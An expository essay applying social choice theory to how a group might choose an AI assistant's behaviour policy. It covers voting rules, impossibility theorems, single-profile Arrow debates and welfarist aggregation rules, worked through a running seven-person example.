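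If the group requires only that extra support never hurts a policy, it can also use a quota. Grossi states that under every anonymous and neutral rule of this kind, a policy wins if its support reaches some fixed number above half, and otherwise the policies tie. A quota of five out of seven would leave P and R tied. The group would probably then keep its existing policy, which violates neutrality but may still be reasonable if changing the assistant is expensive or hard to reverse.

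A group can't get this justification for three policies just by voting on two at a time. In the cycle, each policy beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the winner depends on which two the group votes on first. Q wins the second vote if the group starts with P and R, but P wins it if the group starts with R and Q.

### When equal treatment conflicts with a single winner

The rules so far can end in a tie, but a group has to deploy exactly one policy. Requiring a single winner can conflict with treating all people equally and all policies equally. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, gives a short proof for two people and two policies.

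Suppose Ana prefers the careful policy, Ben prefers the quick one, and a rule chooses the careful policy. If we swap the two policies in both rankings, neutrality requires the choice to switch to the quick policy. But Ana now prefers the quick policy and Ben the careful one. This is the original profile with the people swapped, so anonymity requires the choice to stay the same. The same contradiction follows if the rule initially chooses the quick policy.

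For larger numbers, a theorem by Hervé Moulin gives the condition. An anonymous and neutral rule that always chooses a single winner exists exactly when the number of alternatives is not a sum of divisors of the number of voters. Only divisors greater than 1 count, and the sum can be a single divisor or include the same divisor more than once. Moulin set the result as a problem with hints, and *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) gives a proof.

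For seven people, the only divisor greater than 1 is 7. Three is not a sum of sevens, so a suitable rule exists for three policies. For six people, the divisors greater than 1 are 2, 3 and 6. Three is one of them, so no suitable rule exists. The conflict arises when two people rank P, R, Q, two rank R, Q, P, and two rank Q, P, R. Replacing P with R, R with Q, and Q with P in every ranking produces the same six rankings, held by different people. Anonymity therefore requires the winner to stay the same, but neutrality requires the winner to be replaced in the same way, so no single policy can satisfy both.

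The theorem allows a rule to choose a policy that everybody thinks worse than another. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2015) reports Moulin's stricter condition for rules that never do this. The number of voters must have no common factor greater than 1 with any whole number up to the number of policies. With three policies, a group of seven still meets this condition, but a group of two meets only the theorem's weaker one. Suppose one of the two people ranks the policies P, Q, R and the other ranks them Q, P, R. Exchanging P and Q in both rankings gives the same two rankings, now held by the opposite people. An anonymous and neutral rule with a single winner must therefore choose R, the only policy that the exchange doesn't move, even though both people rank it last.

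Even when a suitable rule exists, familiar rules may not qualify. Bubboloni and Gori state that the Borda count, like several other standard rules, guarantees a single winner only with two alternatives and an odd number of voters. In the seven-person example, P and R would tie at 8 points each if person 4 alone moved R to last place. Breaking ties by a fixed list of policies violates neutrality, and letting one person break them violates anonymity. Xia shows how to break ties so that all three requirements hold in every profile where they can hold together, and gives an efficient method for complete rankings.

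A group might instead accept a weaker form of equality. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (Dhar, Mittal and Thomas, 2026) describes a rule for six voters and two candidates. A candidate with four or more votes wins. For each of the ten possible three-against-three splits, the rule specifies in advance which trio wins. The winning trios form a symmetrical pattern in which everybody plays the same role, so nobody has more influence than anybody else. The rule is still not strictly anonymous, since exchanging two people's votes can change the result.

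Dhar and colleagues determine exactly when a voting rule for two candidates can give everyone equal influence without ties. If influence means the chance of being the voter who completes a winning side when people join it in random order, such a rule exists unless the number of voters is 2, 4, 8, 16 or a higher power of 2. If it means the chance that joining a random set of the other voters makes that set a winning side, such a rule exists unless there are 2, 4 or 8 voters. With six voters, a losing trio might still ask why the other three won, and the only answer would be that the list had to favour one side. A coin toss would be easier to explain. It treats people and policies equally and produces one policy, although the rule no longer determines which.

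### Voting over every possible policy

All these votes need a shortlist. Alamdari and colleagues avoid one by holding the vote over every policy at once, with each policy's occupancy frequencies treated as a point in a many-sided shape. The Borda count normally scores an option by how many others rank below it. Here there are infinitely many policies, so a person's score for a policy is instead the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies she likes less. This share depends only on her ranking, so doubling all her rewards doesn't change it.

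In an invented example, one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. A policy consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so the set of all policies forms a triangle. Each of three people objects to a different response and doesn't mind the other two. If a policy gives A with probability a, the person who objects to A prefers that policy to those in a share (1 − a)² of the triangle's area.

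The volume version of the Borda count adds up these shares. The equal mix gives everyone a share of 4/9, for a total of 1.33. Always choosing response A gives a share of 0 to the person who objects to it and 1 to each of the other two, for a total of 2. No policy has a higher total, so the Borda count selects a policy that always gives the same one of the three responses, even though one person objects to it.

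Alamdari and colleagues also adapt two fairness standards that rule this out. The proportional veto core gives any fraction of the people the power to veto the same fraction of the policies. One of three people can therefore block a policy if she prefers more than two thirds of the triangle to it. In the example, this rules out any policy that gives one response with a probability above about 42%. The equal mix survives because neither one person nor any pair can block it. A policy that meets this standard always exists if the standard allows a small margin of error. The algorithm finds one by letting each of the n people in turn cut away the part of the remaining shape that she likes least, up to about 1/n of the original volume.

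Quantile fairness depends on the person who ranks the policy lowest. A policy is q-quantile fair if everybody likes it at least as much as a share q of all policies, and the max-quantile rule chooses the policy with the highest q. In the example, this is the equal mix, with q = 4/9. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a q of at least 1/e, about 37%, however many people there are and whatever they want. The centre of mass of the shape achieves this, by a geometric theorem of Branko Grünbaum. A q-quantile fair policy also has at least a fraction q of the highest possible Borda score.

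Measuring by volume makes the results depend on how the designer lists the responses. Suppose the list includes two wordings of A, and the person who objects to A dislikes both equally. The triangle becomes a solid with four corners, and policies that often give some form of A take up a larger share of it. The max-quantile rule now gives some form of A with a probability of about 53% instead of a third, although nobody's opinion has changed. This is the same problem as adding P′ to the shortlist, and language models can word almost any answer in many ways.

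### Experiments and computation

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation with five warehouses, each of which could be normal, at risk or the site of an incident, giving 243 (3⁵) possible situations. At each step the system could inspect one warehouse, which returned it to normal, or do nothing. Each simulated person cared about particular warehouses and lost between 100 and 250 points, multiplied by a personal scale factor, for each incident there. One scenario had five people who each cared about one warehouse, and the other had ten people who each cared about a random set.

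Each person's result is on a scale from 0 for her worst policy to 1 for her best, and results are averaged over 10 simulated cases. The Gini index measures inequality, so lower is better. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of people's results, so higher is better. The utilitarian rule maximises total reward, and the egalitarian rule maximises the lowest reward. Under 90% approval, a person approves a policy if she likes it at least as much as 90% of all policies by volume.

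| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The max-quantile rule gave the most equal results in both scenarios. With ten people, the Borda count had slightly higher Nash welfare but more inequality. The utilitarian rule reached its high total by almost ignoring one person.

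The design of this comparison partly determines its result. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules used rewards that included the scale factors, but the researchers removed those factors before measuring the results. That is fair if the factors are arbitrary, as they would be if people's reward scales couldn't be compared. But if a larger factor meant that a person had more to lose, the utilitarian rule would be right to give her more weight, and its results in the table would look worse for doing so. The experiment shows that the volume-based rules are robust to arbitrary scales and workable for problems of this size, where each ran in under ten minutes.

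Larger problems may be much harder. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding the policy that is ideal for the most people is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. In their proof, each person is a point in a network, and each link between two people is a situation in which they want opposite actions. Finding the best policy then means finding the largest set of points with no links between them, which is known to be hard. Even getting reasonably close to the maximum is hard. Approval voting is also NP-hard if people approve only policies that beat more than 7/8 of the alternatives. If the threshold is 1/e or lower, some policy satisfies everyone, and it can be found efficiently given a way to measure volumes. The difficulty of the Borda version was unknown when the paper appeared, though Alamdari and colleagues suspected that it is NP-hard too.

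Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that scaling beyond thousands of people, situations and actions will require better algorithms. A language model encounters far more situations than that, so for now a group choosing a model's policy would still have to vote on a shortlist.

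## Does Arrow's theorem apply when there is only one preference profile?

Arrow's theorem says that no rule for combining rankings meets his five conditions. It depends on comparing what a rule does for one preference profile with what it does for others, but the seven people who share an assistant have only one profile. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that such comparisons are irrelevant because a society's tastes are given. Paul Samuelson repeated the objection for decades. Three people can rank three alternatives in 2,197 combinations, and in 1967 he wrote that a judgement about their welfare needs just one of these: "It could be any one, but it is only one." *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2005) reconstructs the dispute that followed.

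### What Samuelson was defending

Samuelson wanted to protect an idea that Abram Bergson had introduced in 1938. A Bergson–Samuelson welfare function, E, gives every social state a number, and a higher number means a better state. If E satisfies Pareto indifference, it can take the form

E(x) = W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)).

The utilities here only record each person's ranking. We can replace one person's numbers with others in the same order if we also change W to keep E the same. So W depends on both the profile and the numbers chosen to represent it.

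Bergson and Samuelson left the form of W open, and Samuelson did not sketch an example based on rankings alone until 1977. Fleurbaey and Mongin give a more explicit example, building on work by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler. Suppose a group divides a stock of goods. For each person, we find the fraction of the whole stock that she would like as much as her own share. The value of the division is the smallest of these fractions. If Ana likes her share as much as 40% of the stock and Ben likes his as much as 55%, the value is 0.40. If another division raises Ana's fraction to 45% and lowers Ben's to 46%, it is better because its value is 0.45.

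This function has no dictator and treats people alike. It compares people by fractions of a stock of goods, so it needs no common scale of utility. The max-quantile rule works similarly for AI policies, comparing people by the share of all policies that each person likes no more than the policy being assessed.

### Impossibility results within one profile

*The Death of Welfare Economics*, a history of the controversy, reports that Arrow maintained from the start that his theorem had devastating consequences for Bergson and Samuelson's function, though he seemed to soften his position in the early 1980s. Arrow and Amartya Sen pointed out that Samuelson wanted every society to have a welfare function, whatever its tastes. Samuelson was therefore considering many profiles too, but he rejected any requirement that the rankings for different profiles be consistent with one another.

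Robert Parks published an impossibility result that needed only one profile in 1976, as did Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, working independently, and Peter Hammond. Arrow's independence condition compares two profiles, so they replaced it with a condition now called single-profile neutrality. Under this condition, if each person ranks policy w against policy z the same way they rank x against y, the group must do so too. This is more demanding than a ban on favouring a policy by name.

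Parks concluded that a Bergson–Samuelson function must either compare people's utilities or be dictatorial. Kemp and Ng at first called their conditions reasonable, then said that neutrality merely expressed the requirement that only individual rankings count. Robert Pollak gave the clearest version of the theorem in 1979 and thought almost every result in social choice probably had a single-profile counterpart. Kevin Roberts (1980) examined how single-profile and multi-profile results are related, and Ariel Rubinstein (1984) studied the same question using mathematical logic.

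Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that using only rankings does not commit anyone to neutrality. In their view, Parks and Roberts were wrong to keep W fixed when the utility numbers change. The division of goods gives a counterexample. Moving Ana and Ben from fractions of 40% and 55% to 45% and 46% raises the value from 0.40 to 0.45. Moving them from 46% and 45% to 55% and 40% lowers it from 0.45 to 0.40. Both moves help Ana and hurt Ben, so neutrality would require the group to judge them alike. The impossibility results therefore apply only to a group that accepts neutrality for some other reason.

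### A theorem and its proof

In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Feldman and Serrano (2008) prove a version for two or more people and three or more alternatives. As in Arrow's proof, a set of people is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree, but here only their agreements in the one actual profile count. They show that a complete and transitive collective ranking cannot satisfy weak Pareto and also meet these three conditions.

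- **Neutrality/monotonicity:** suppose that everyone who prefers x to y also prefers w to z, and that everyone who prefers z to w also prefers y to x. Then if the group prefers x to y, it must prefer w to z.
- **Complex diversity:** for every decisive set V with at least two members, there are three alternatives x, y and z that people rank as in the table below, where V₁ and V₂ are two non-empty parts that together make up V.
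- **No dictator:** there is nobody whose every strict preference the group shares.

| Place | People in V₁ | People in V₂ | Everyone outside V |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x | z | y |
| Second | y | x | z |
| Third | z | y | x |

The proof begins by showing that if a set of people V prevails once against everyone else, it is decisive, meaning that it always prevails. Suppose that everyone in V prefers x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and the group prefers x. If everyone in V also prefers w to z, for any other pair w and z, then w has at least as much support against z as x had against y, and no more opposition. By neutrality/monotonicity, the group must prefer w to z, so V is decisive.

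By weak Pareto, the set of all people is decisive. Let V be a decisive set that contains no smaller decisive set, and suppose it has two or more members. Complex diversity then supplies the three alternatives in the table. Everyone in V prefers x to y, so the group ranks x above y. There are two possibilities for how the group ranks x and z.

1. The group ranks z at least as high as x. Since x is above y, z is also above y. Only the people in V₂ prefer z to y, so they have got their way against everyone else, and V₂ is decisive.
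2. The group ranks x above z. Only the people in V₁ prefer x to z, so V₁ is decisive.

Either way, V contains a smaller decisive set, which contradicts the choice of V. So V has only one member, and that person is a dictator.

Arrow's proof can use any rankings, because his rule has to work for all of them. When there is only one profile, it must already contain the rankings the proof uses, so the single-profile theorem requires a diversity condition. Neutrality then lets the proof extend a result from one pair of alternatives to another. Arrow's proof does this through other profiles, with the help of independence.

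### Testing the theorem on the seven people

The theorem does not apply to P, Q and R because the group's rankings of them do not satisfy complex diversity. Since the whole group is decisive, that condition requires two policies that all seven people rank in the same order. No pair of these policies qualifies, since even R against Q splits the group six to one. Weak Pareto therefore has no effect, and a three-way tie satisfies every condition except complex diversity.

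The same is true of a majority cycle among three people and three alternatives. This profile has no unanimous pair either, so it does not satisfy complex diversity as Feldman and Serrano define it, although they claim it does.

A tie doesn't tell the group which policy to deploy, however, and neutrality still restricts the other rankings. Persons 1 to 4 prefer P to both R and Q, while persons 5 to 7 prefer both to P. P must therefore rank above both of the others, below both, or level with both. The Borda count ranks R first, P second and Q third, so it violates single-profile neutrality. If the group wants one policy at the top and accepts neutrality/monotonicity, only three rankings remain:

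- P, R, Q, which is the ranking of persons 1 to 4;
- R, Q, P, which is the ranking of persons 5 and 6;
- Q, R, P, which is the ranking of person 7.

Each makes somebody a dictator by the theorem's definition. Majority voting gives P, R, Q, so each of persons 1 to 4 counts as a dictator simply for agreeing with the result. Feldman and Serrano call such dictators innocuous, and give the example of a committee of five in which three members have identical preferences and the majority rules.

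Now suppose the shortlist also includes R′, a slightly worse copy of R that everyone ranks just below it. The group must rank R above R′, so P cannot tie with both. Neutrality requires P to do equally well against Q, R and R′, so P must come first or last. For the same reason, Q must rank above both versions of R or below both. The only rankings left are those of persons 1 to 4, persons 5 and 6, and person 7, each with R′ just after R. The three-way tie is no longer possible, and every ranking that meets the other conditions has a dictator.

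Strictly speaking, R′ still doesn't satisfy complex diversity, which must hold for every decisive set of two or more people. It now holds for the whole group, with R as x, R′ as y and P as z, but not for the set of persons 1 and 2, who have the same ranking and so can't be divided in the required way. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Feldman and Serrano (2007) require the division only for decisive sets of the smallest size. That weaker condition holds here because the smallest decisive set in each of the three rankings is a single person, so there is nothing to divide.

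Where people rank the new policy matters as much as their agreement that it is worse than R. If everyone ranks it last, a social ranking that ties P, Q and R and puts the new policy below them satisfies weak Pareto and neutrality without a dictator.

A short menu of AI policies has far too few alternatives to meet earlier diversity conditions. Parks estimates that his condition requires at least 3ⁿ alternatives for n people, which is 2,187 for seven. Pollak's requires every possible combination of people's rankings of three alternatives to occur somewhere in the profile. For seven people there are 46,656 such combinations, even if we exclude ties and treat combinations that differ only in the names of the alternatives as the same. The example with R′ shows that four policies can be enough to force a dictator.

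A group can avoid this by first removing every policy that everyone thinks worse than another on the list. If no pair remains that everyone ranks the same way, a complete tie is consistent with the other conditions, provided each person has at least one strict preference. But the group still has to break the tie. In the seven-person example, it must give up neutrality/monotonicity to choose a single best policy without adopting some member's entire ranking.

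### Samuelson's chocolates

Samuelson thought that giving up neutrality was no loss. In his 1977 example, two people who both like chocolate are to share 100 chocolates. If person 1 had them all, most observers would approve of giving one to person 2. Person 1 would oppose this change and person 2 would favour it. But they would disagree in the same way about choosing to give person 2 all 100 chocolates over any other division. Neutrality therefore implies that if it is better that person 2 has one chocolate than none, it is better still that person 2 has them all.

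Neutrality has this result because it makes the social ranking depend only on who prefers what, not on how much anyone gains or loses. In the seven-person example, if persons 1 to 4 valued R at 8 instead of 5, nobody's ranking would change, but R's total utility would rise from 34 to 46, compared with 44 for P and 30 for Q. Adding up utilities would then put R above P and P above Q. Neutrality forbids this ranking because the same four people oppose the same three in both comparisons.

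Feldman and Serrano offer two replies. One is that the group need not approve of moving the first chocolate. It could regard all the divisions as equally good, which is consistent with neutrality. This is logically sound, but it doesn't help the group judge between divisions, which is what the group set out to do.

Their other reply is stronger. Majority voting satisfies neutrality, as does any procedure that counts preferences without weighing their strength, so rejecting neutrality means rejecting some very widely used methods. Such methods also suit a group that can't tell whose stakes are higher, but that doesn't show that a group that can tell should ignore the difference.

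Rankings contain some of that information, as the economist David Mayston argued in the 1970s. If R rather than Q replaces P, persons 5 and 6, who rank Q between R and P, gain more, and persons 1 to 4 lose less. Person 7 gains more from Q, but we can tell from the rankings alone that R is the better replacement for the other six. Kemp and Ng held that a method based only on rankings must ignore such differences. Fleurbaey and Mongin side with Mayston because the differences come from the rankings and stay the same whatever utility numbers represent those rankings.

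Pollak had a related objection to neutrality in politics. If some jurors can choose the foreman against the wishes of the rest, neutrality implies that they can also convict the defendant against those wishes. For an AI assistant, it would imply that if persons 1 to 4 can impose a chattier tone on the other three, they can also impose a policy of answering questions about person 7's private affairs. A group that wants to require a larger majority for the privacy decision than for the tone decision has to reject neutrality.

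### Should preferences that nobody has count?

In *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, Nguyen (2019) accepts that there is only one actual profile, but reports an argument by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm that other profiles still matter, because the justice of a procedure depends partly on what it would have done if people's preferences had been different.

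In the seven-person example, majority voting ranks the policies P, R, Q, and so does a rule that always follows person 1, so we can't tell the two rules apart from the actual result alone. But if person 1 had ranked the policies Q, R, P, the majority would have chosen R, by four votes to three over P and by five to two over Q, whereas the other rule would have chosen Q. Person 7 could reasonably accept P if a majority vote chose it but object if person 1 alone decided.

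Feldman and Serrano use the same kind of reasoning to explain why dictatorship is bad even though some dictators are innocuous. They work with a single profile, but they justify their condition against dictatorship by pointing out that there can be other worlds, each with its own single profile, in which a dictator would be unacceptable.

Under Kolm's principle, a group needs to choose only for its actual preferences and options, but must justify its choice by what it would have chosen in other appropriate situations. Weymark (2005), in *On Kolm's Use of Epistemic Counterfactuals in Social Choice Theory*, notes that the principle doesn't identify these situations, which leaves open which other preference profiles count. Weymark proposes that they are the situations an impartial person behind a veil of ignorance would think possible, not knowing which one is actual.

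Some preferences may be so central to a person that she couldn't be the same person without them. Nguyen's example is strongly held religious beliefs. If person 7 wants the cautious policy for a reason of this kind, it may make no sense to ask how a rule would have treated person 7 as an enthusiast for P. This objection rules out some of the imagined profiles, but there are usually others in which different members change their minds.

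Arrow considered many profiles because a rule's designer may not yet know what people prefer. Nguyen observes that this reason weakens if the designer belongs to the group, since she presumably knows her own preferences. Fixing one person's ranking makes Arrow's remaining conditions consistent, as long as that person is not indifferent between all the alternatives. But the rules this allows are unattractive. Suppose person 1 is known to rank P first. The group could always put P first and let person 2 decide between R and Q. This satisfies weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship, but gives the other five people no say.

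Nguyen proves that, under every such rule and for any three alternatives, either the person with the fixed ranking settles the order of at least two of them, or some other person settles the order of all three. Knowing one member's preferences in advance therefore does little to help a designer who wants everyone's views to count.

### Choosing a procedure and choosing a policy

How much other profiles matter depends on what the group is deciding. A developer that plans to survey a new group of users for each new model is choosing a procedure. The profiles it considers in advance may well occur, and the procedure's result for each one may then affect people. Arrow's theorem applies directly if the developer accepts his conditions. If seven people have already stated their preferences and will choose only once, they need to rank three policies, and they can do that without deciding how they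 would have ranked them under every other profile.

Samuelson similarly accepted Arrow's conditions as plausible for a political constitution but rejected them for judgements about welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that independence is questionable in politics too, since the Borda count, a well-established electoral procedure, violates it. They conclude that the number of profiles was a distraction and that the two sides should have argued about independence and neutrality.

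Kolm's argument can be right without justifying either condition. If the seven people justify P by its majority support, they should admit that R would have won had person 1 reversed her ranking. A group that justifies R by its Borda score should likewise say what it would have chosen in other cases, and it can do so by applying the Borda count to them. Considering other profiles helps to show whether a group is following the reason it gives, but ignoring everyone's views about third policies needs a separate argument.

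## What do welfare-based methods choose, and what must be comparable between people?

Welfare-based methods start from the utility profile, so they can use information that rankings leave out, such as how much each person gains or loses. Welfarism is the view that only people's welfare levels matter in ranking the policies. A welfarist can value privacy or free speech, but only because they make people's lives go better. Everything else about a policy, such as whether the assistant stores conversations or which users work hardest, is non-welfare information.

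### Two welfarism theorems

The argument for welfarism rests on Pareto indifference, the condition that two policies are equally good if everybody is equally well off under both. In 1991 Robert Goodin defended the principle that one alternative can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. This principle implies Pareto indifference. A group that rejects the principle may make changes that benefit nobody and harm some of its members.

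Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, combine Pareto indifference with two conditions on a method for ranking three or more alternatives.

- **Unlimited domain:** the method gives a ranking for every possible combination of utilities and non-welfare information.
- **Binary independence:** the ranking of two policies depends only on the utilities and non-welfare information of those two.

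A method with an unlimited domain satisfies Pareto indifference and binary independence if and only if it is welfarist. A welfarist method ranks any two policies by comparing their utility lists, and it uses the same ranking of utility lists for every profile.

Binary independence by itself allows non-welfare information to affect the ranking, but combining it with Pareto indifference rules this out. Suppose the assistant stores conversations under P. Let a third policy, T, delete them but give everyone the same utilities as P. By Pareto indifference, P and T are equally good, so the group must rank them the same way against R. Now change P so that it also deletes conversations, leaving everyone's utilities the same. Neither T nor R has changed, so by binary independence their ranking stays the same. P and T are still equally good, so P's ranking against R also stays the same. Storing conversations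 therefore affects the ranking only through people's welfare.

The proof changes the facts while holding everyone's utility fixed, so it needs the unlimited domain. Blackorby and colleagues give a two-person example where only two patterns of facts are possible and no pair of alternatives has the same facts in both. The group could add up utilities under one pattern and give the worse-off person three times the weight of the better-off person under the other. This rule satisfies the remaining conditions but is not welfarist.

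A group with only one profile can't vary the facts in this way, but it needs fewer assumptions. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Anonymous Single-Profile Welfarism*, restate a theorem that two of them proved with John Weymark in 1990. If the group has a complete and transitive ranking of the policies, Pareto indifference alone is equivalent to welfarism.

To prove this, we rank one utility list at least as high as another if the group ranks some policy with the first list at least as high as some policy with the second. We must check that the choice of policies doesn't matter. Suppose x and x′ both have the first list, y and y′ both have the second, and the group ranks x at least as high as y. By Pareto indifference, x′ ties with x and y′ ties with y, so by transitivity x′ ranks at least as high as y′. The ranking of lists is complete and transitive because the group's ranking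 of policies is. Conversely, if the lists determine the ranking, two policies with the same list must tie.

Nebel (2024) emphasises in *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism* that transitivity is essential here. Without it, the group could treat x and x′ as equally good but prefer only one of them to y.

The single-profile theorem has very little force for P, Q and R. Any two of these policies differ in utility for at least one person, so Pareto indifference does not restrict the ranking. The group could rank the policies alphabetically, or by how much money each makes for the developer, and still count as welfarist by the formal definition. Blackorby and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore regard the multi-profile theorem as more powerful. Neither theorem requires the group to treat people alike, since a rule that counted person 1's welfare twice would still use only welfare.

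### Three ways to combine utilities

A group that judges policies only by their effects on welfare, and treats everyone's welfare alike, still has many rules to choose from. Three of the best-known rules select three different policies in the seven-person example.

| Rule | P | R | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: highest sum | 44 | 34 | 30 | P |
| Nash: highest product | 0 | 45,000 | 25,600 | R |
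| Leximin: highest utility for the worst-off person | 0 | 2 | 4 | Q |

The utilitarian rule chooses the policy with the highest sum of utilities, which is P, even though person 7 gets nothing from it. Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams objected that people count as individuals in this calculation no more than petrol tanks do in an analysis of national petrol consumption. A common reply is that maximising the sum often favours the badly off, because an extra unit of money or help usually does more good for someone who has little. The utilities in the table already include any such effect, so the rule still chooses P.

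The Nash rule ranks policies by the product of everyone's utilities, so it depends on proportional changes. Moving from Q to R raises the utilities of persons 1 to 4 by 25% each and those of persons 5 and 6 by 20% each, but halves person 7's. The product rises by about 76%. P's product is zero because person 7 gets no utility from it, and it would stay zero however much the others gained.

If all utilities are positive, maximising their product is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. The product rule is therefore one of the rules that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, call generalized utilitarian. These rules transform each utility in the same way before adding them up, and some favour more equal distributions. Square roots favour equality less strongly than logarithms, and with square roots P would still win, with a sum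 of 16 against 15.3 for R. All these rules also ignore people whom a decision doesn't affect. If persons 5 and 6 were each equally well off under two policies, their utility levels wouldn't affect the choice between those policies.

Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off person. If two policies tie on the lowest utility, it compares the second-lowest, and so on. Q wins, and it would still win if P were worth a thousand times more to persons 1 to 4. If Q gave person 7 only 2 points, it would tie with R on the lowest utility, and R would win because its second-lowest utility is 5 and Q's is 4. *MaxMin-RLHF*, by Chakraborty and colleagues, applies a similar idea to training language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among the methods that make the aggregation rule more explicit, and cautions that some work of this kind exists only as preprints.

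These rules can also choose from a continuous range of policies. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that describing a model by its impact vector makes it easy to use objectives other than the sum. In the earlier example with medical and legal questions, the policy with the highest sum gave the two people 1.5 and 1. Leximin would lower the probability of the detailed medical answer from 1 to 5/6, which gives both people about 1.17 and reduces the total from 2.5 to about 2.33.

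### What each rule must compare

Blackorby and colleagues note that a group can avoid Arrow's impossibility result if its method uses utilities that are comparable between people to some degree. How comparable they must be depends on the method, and we can test this by changing the utilities and seeing whether the method's choice changes. In the table, only person 7's utilities change, and person 7 ranks the policies Q, R, P in every row.

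| Person 7's utilities from P, R and Q | Utilitarian | Nash | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 (original) | P | R | Q |
| 0, 10, 20 (multiplied by five) | Q | R | R |
| 10, 12, 14 (increased by ten) | P | P | R |

The utilitarian rule must compare one person's gains and losses with another's. Multiplying person 7's utilities by five makes the sums 44 for P, 42 for R and 46 for Q, so Q wins instead of P. As with the scale factors in the warehouse experiment, the change is right only if the larger numbers reflect higher stakes for person 7.

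This rule doesn't require levels of welfare to be comparable between people. Adding 10 to all of person 7's utilities adds 10 to every policy's sum, so P still has the highest sum. Blackorby and colleagues call this kind of measurement cardinal unit comparability. We may add a different constant to each person's utilities, but any multiplier must be positive and the same for everyone.

Leximin requires comparing who is worse off than whom, so its result can change if person 7's numbers move up while everyone else's stay the same. It does not require comparing gains and losses. Suppose every 9 became 6.25 and all other numbers stayed the same. This would not change who is worse off than whom, and leximin would still choose Q. But P's sum would fall from 44 to 33, so the utilitarian rule would choose R.

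The Nash rule needs neither comparison, because multiplying one person's utilities by five multiplies every policy's product by five and leaves the ranking unchanged. It does depend on where each person's zero is. Adding 1 point to each of person 7's utilities raises P's product from 0 to 104,976 and R's only to 67,500, so P wins.

The group therefore needs a reason for its choice of zero. Zero could be how well off each person would be with no assistant. If P's intrusions left person 7 worse off than that, person 7's utility from P would be negative, and a product that includes negative numbers no longer measures how good a policy is for the group. Zero could also be each person's worst policy on the shortlist. R would then win, because it is the only policy that is nobody's worst. But removing one policy from the list can then reduce another policy's product to zero, by making it somebody's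 worst.

Having only one profile does not solve this problem, because the group may be sure how well off its members are and still have to decide which numbers represent their welfare.

### Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1

A common solution is to rescale each person's utilities so that her worst policy gets 0 and her best gets 1. Multiplying person 7's original utilities by five, or adding 10 to them, then doesn't change her rescaled utilities or the policy chosen.

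| Policy | Persons 1 to 4, each | Persons 5 and 6, each | Person 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| R | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Q | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

P wins again. This method doesn't need any comparison between people as an input, but it makes one by treating the difference between each person's best and worst policies as equally important. On the original numbers, that difference is 5 points for persons 1 to 4, 4 points for person 7 and only 2 points for persons 5 and 6. A point of welfare for person 5 therefore counts two and a half times as much as a point for person 1. This may be a reasonable way to give everyone an equal say if nobody trusts the original numbers, but as a measure of total welfare it overstates the interests of people who don't much mind which policy they get.

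The result also depends on which policies are on the shortlist. Suppose we add a policy of refusing every request, worth 0 to persons 1 to 4, 4 to persons 5 and 6, and 3 to person 7. Everyone thinks this policy is worse than Q. But it widens the range for persons 1 to 4 from 5 points to 9, so the 4 points each of them loses if R replaces P become 0.44 after rescaling, instead of 0.8. R's sum rises to 4.72 and P's stays at 4, so R wins. As with the Borda count, whoever draws up the shortlist can change the result by adding a policy that has no chance of winning.

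A method like this doesn't follow one fixed ranking of policies, since it puts P above R on one shortlist and R above P on another. Nebel argues that it can still be welfarist, because its choice depends only on how well off people would be under the available policies. He proves that welfarism in this wider sense requires a group to treat policies with the same utilities alike, and to keep its verdicts the same when a policy with the same utilities as another is added or removed. Scaling from 0 to 1 meets these requirements, because a duplicate doesn't change anyone's best or worst result. The objection to scaling is therefore mainly about manipulation and the weights it gives people.

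The group could avoid dependence on the shortlist by fixing the ends of the scale in advance. For example, 0 could mean having no assistant and 1 could mean having the best assistant that current technology allows. Members would still have to accept that the difference between 0 and 1 matters equally to each of them.

### Do reported preferences measure welfare?

Sen objected that preferences can be a poor guide to welfare because people adapt to what they can get. In his words, the underdog copes with inequality by "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". Similarly, a user who has received little except refusals from an assistant may stop hoping for useful answers and say she is content with Q.

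Blackorby and colleagues accept the point about preferences but don't think it refutes welfarism. They argue that utilities should measure how well a person's life goes, counting everything that makes it good, such as health, liberty, understanding and relationships. On some accounts they discuss, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed and perhaps autonomous.

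Their answer protects the theory but makes it harder to apply. Surveys can't measure such utilities directly, so someone has to estimate what users would want if they knew more. A developer who makes these estimates has considerable power over the result. At a minimum, the group should publish people's reported utilities alongside the corrected ones, so that its members can see whether the corrections changed the winner.

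### Policies that are equally good for everyone

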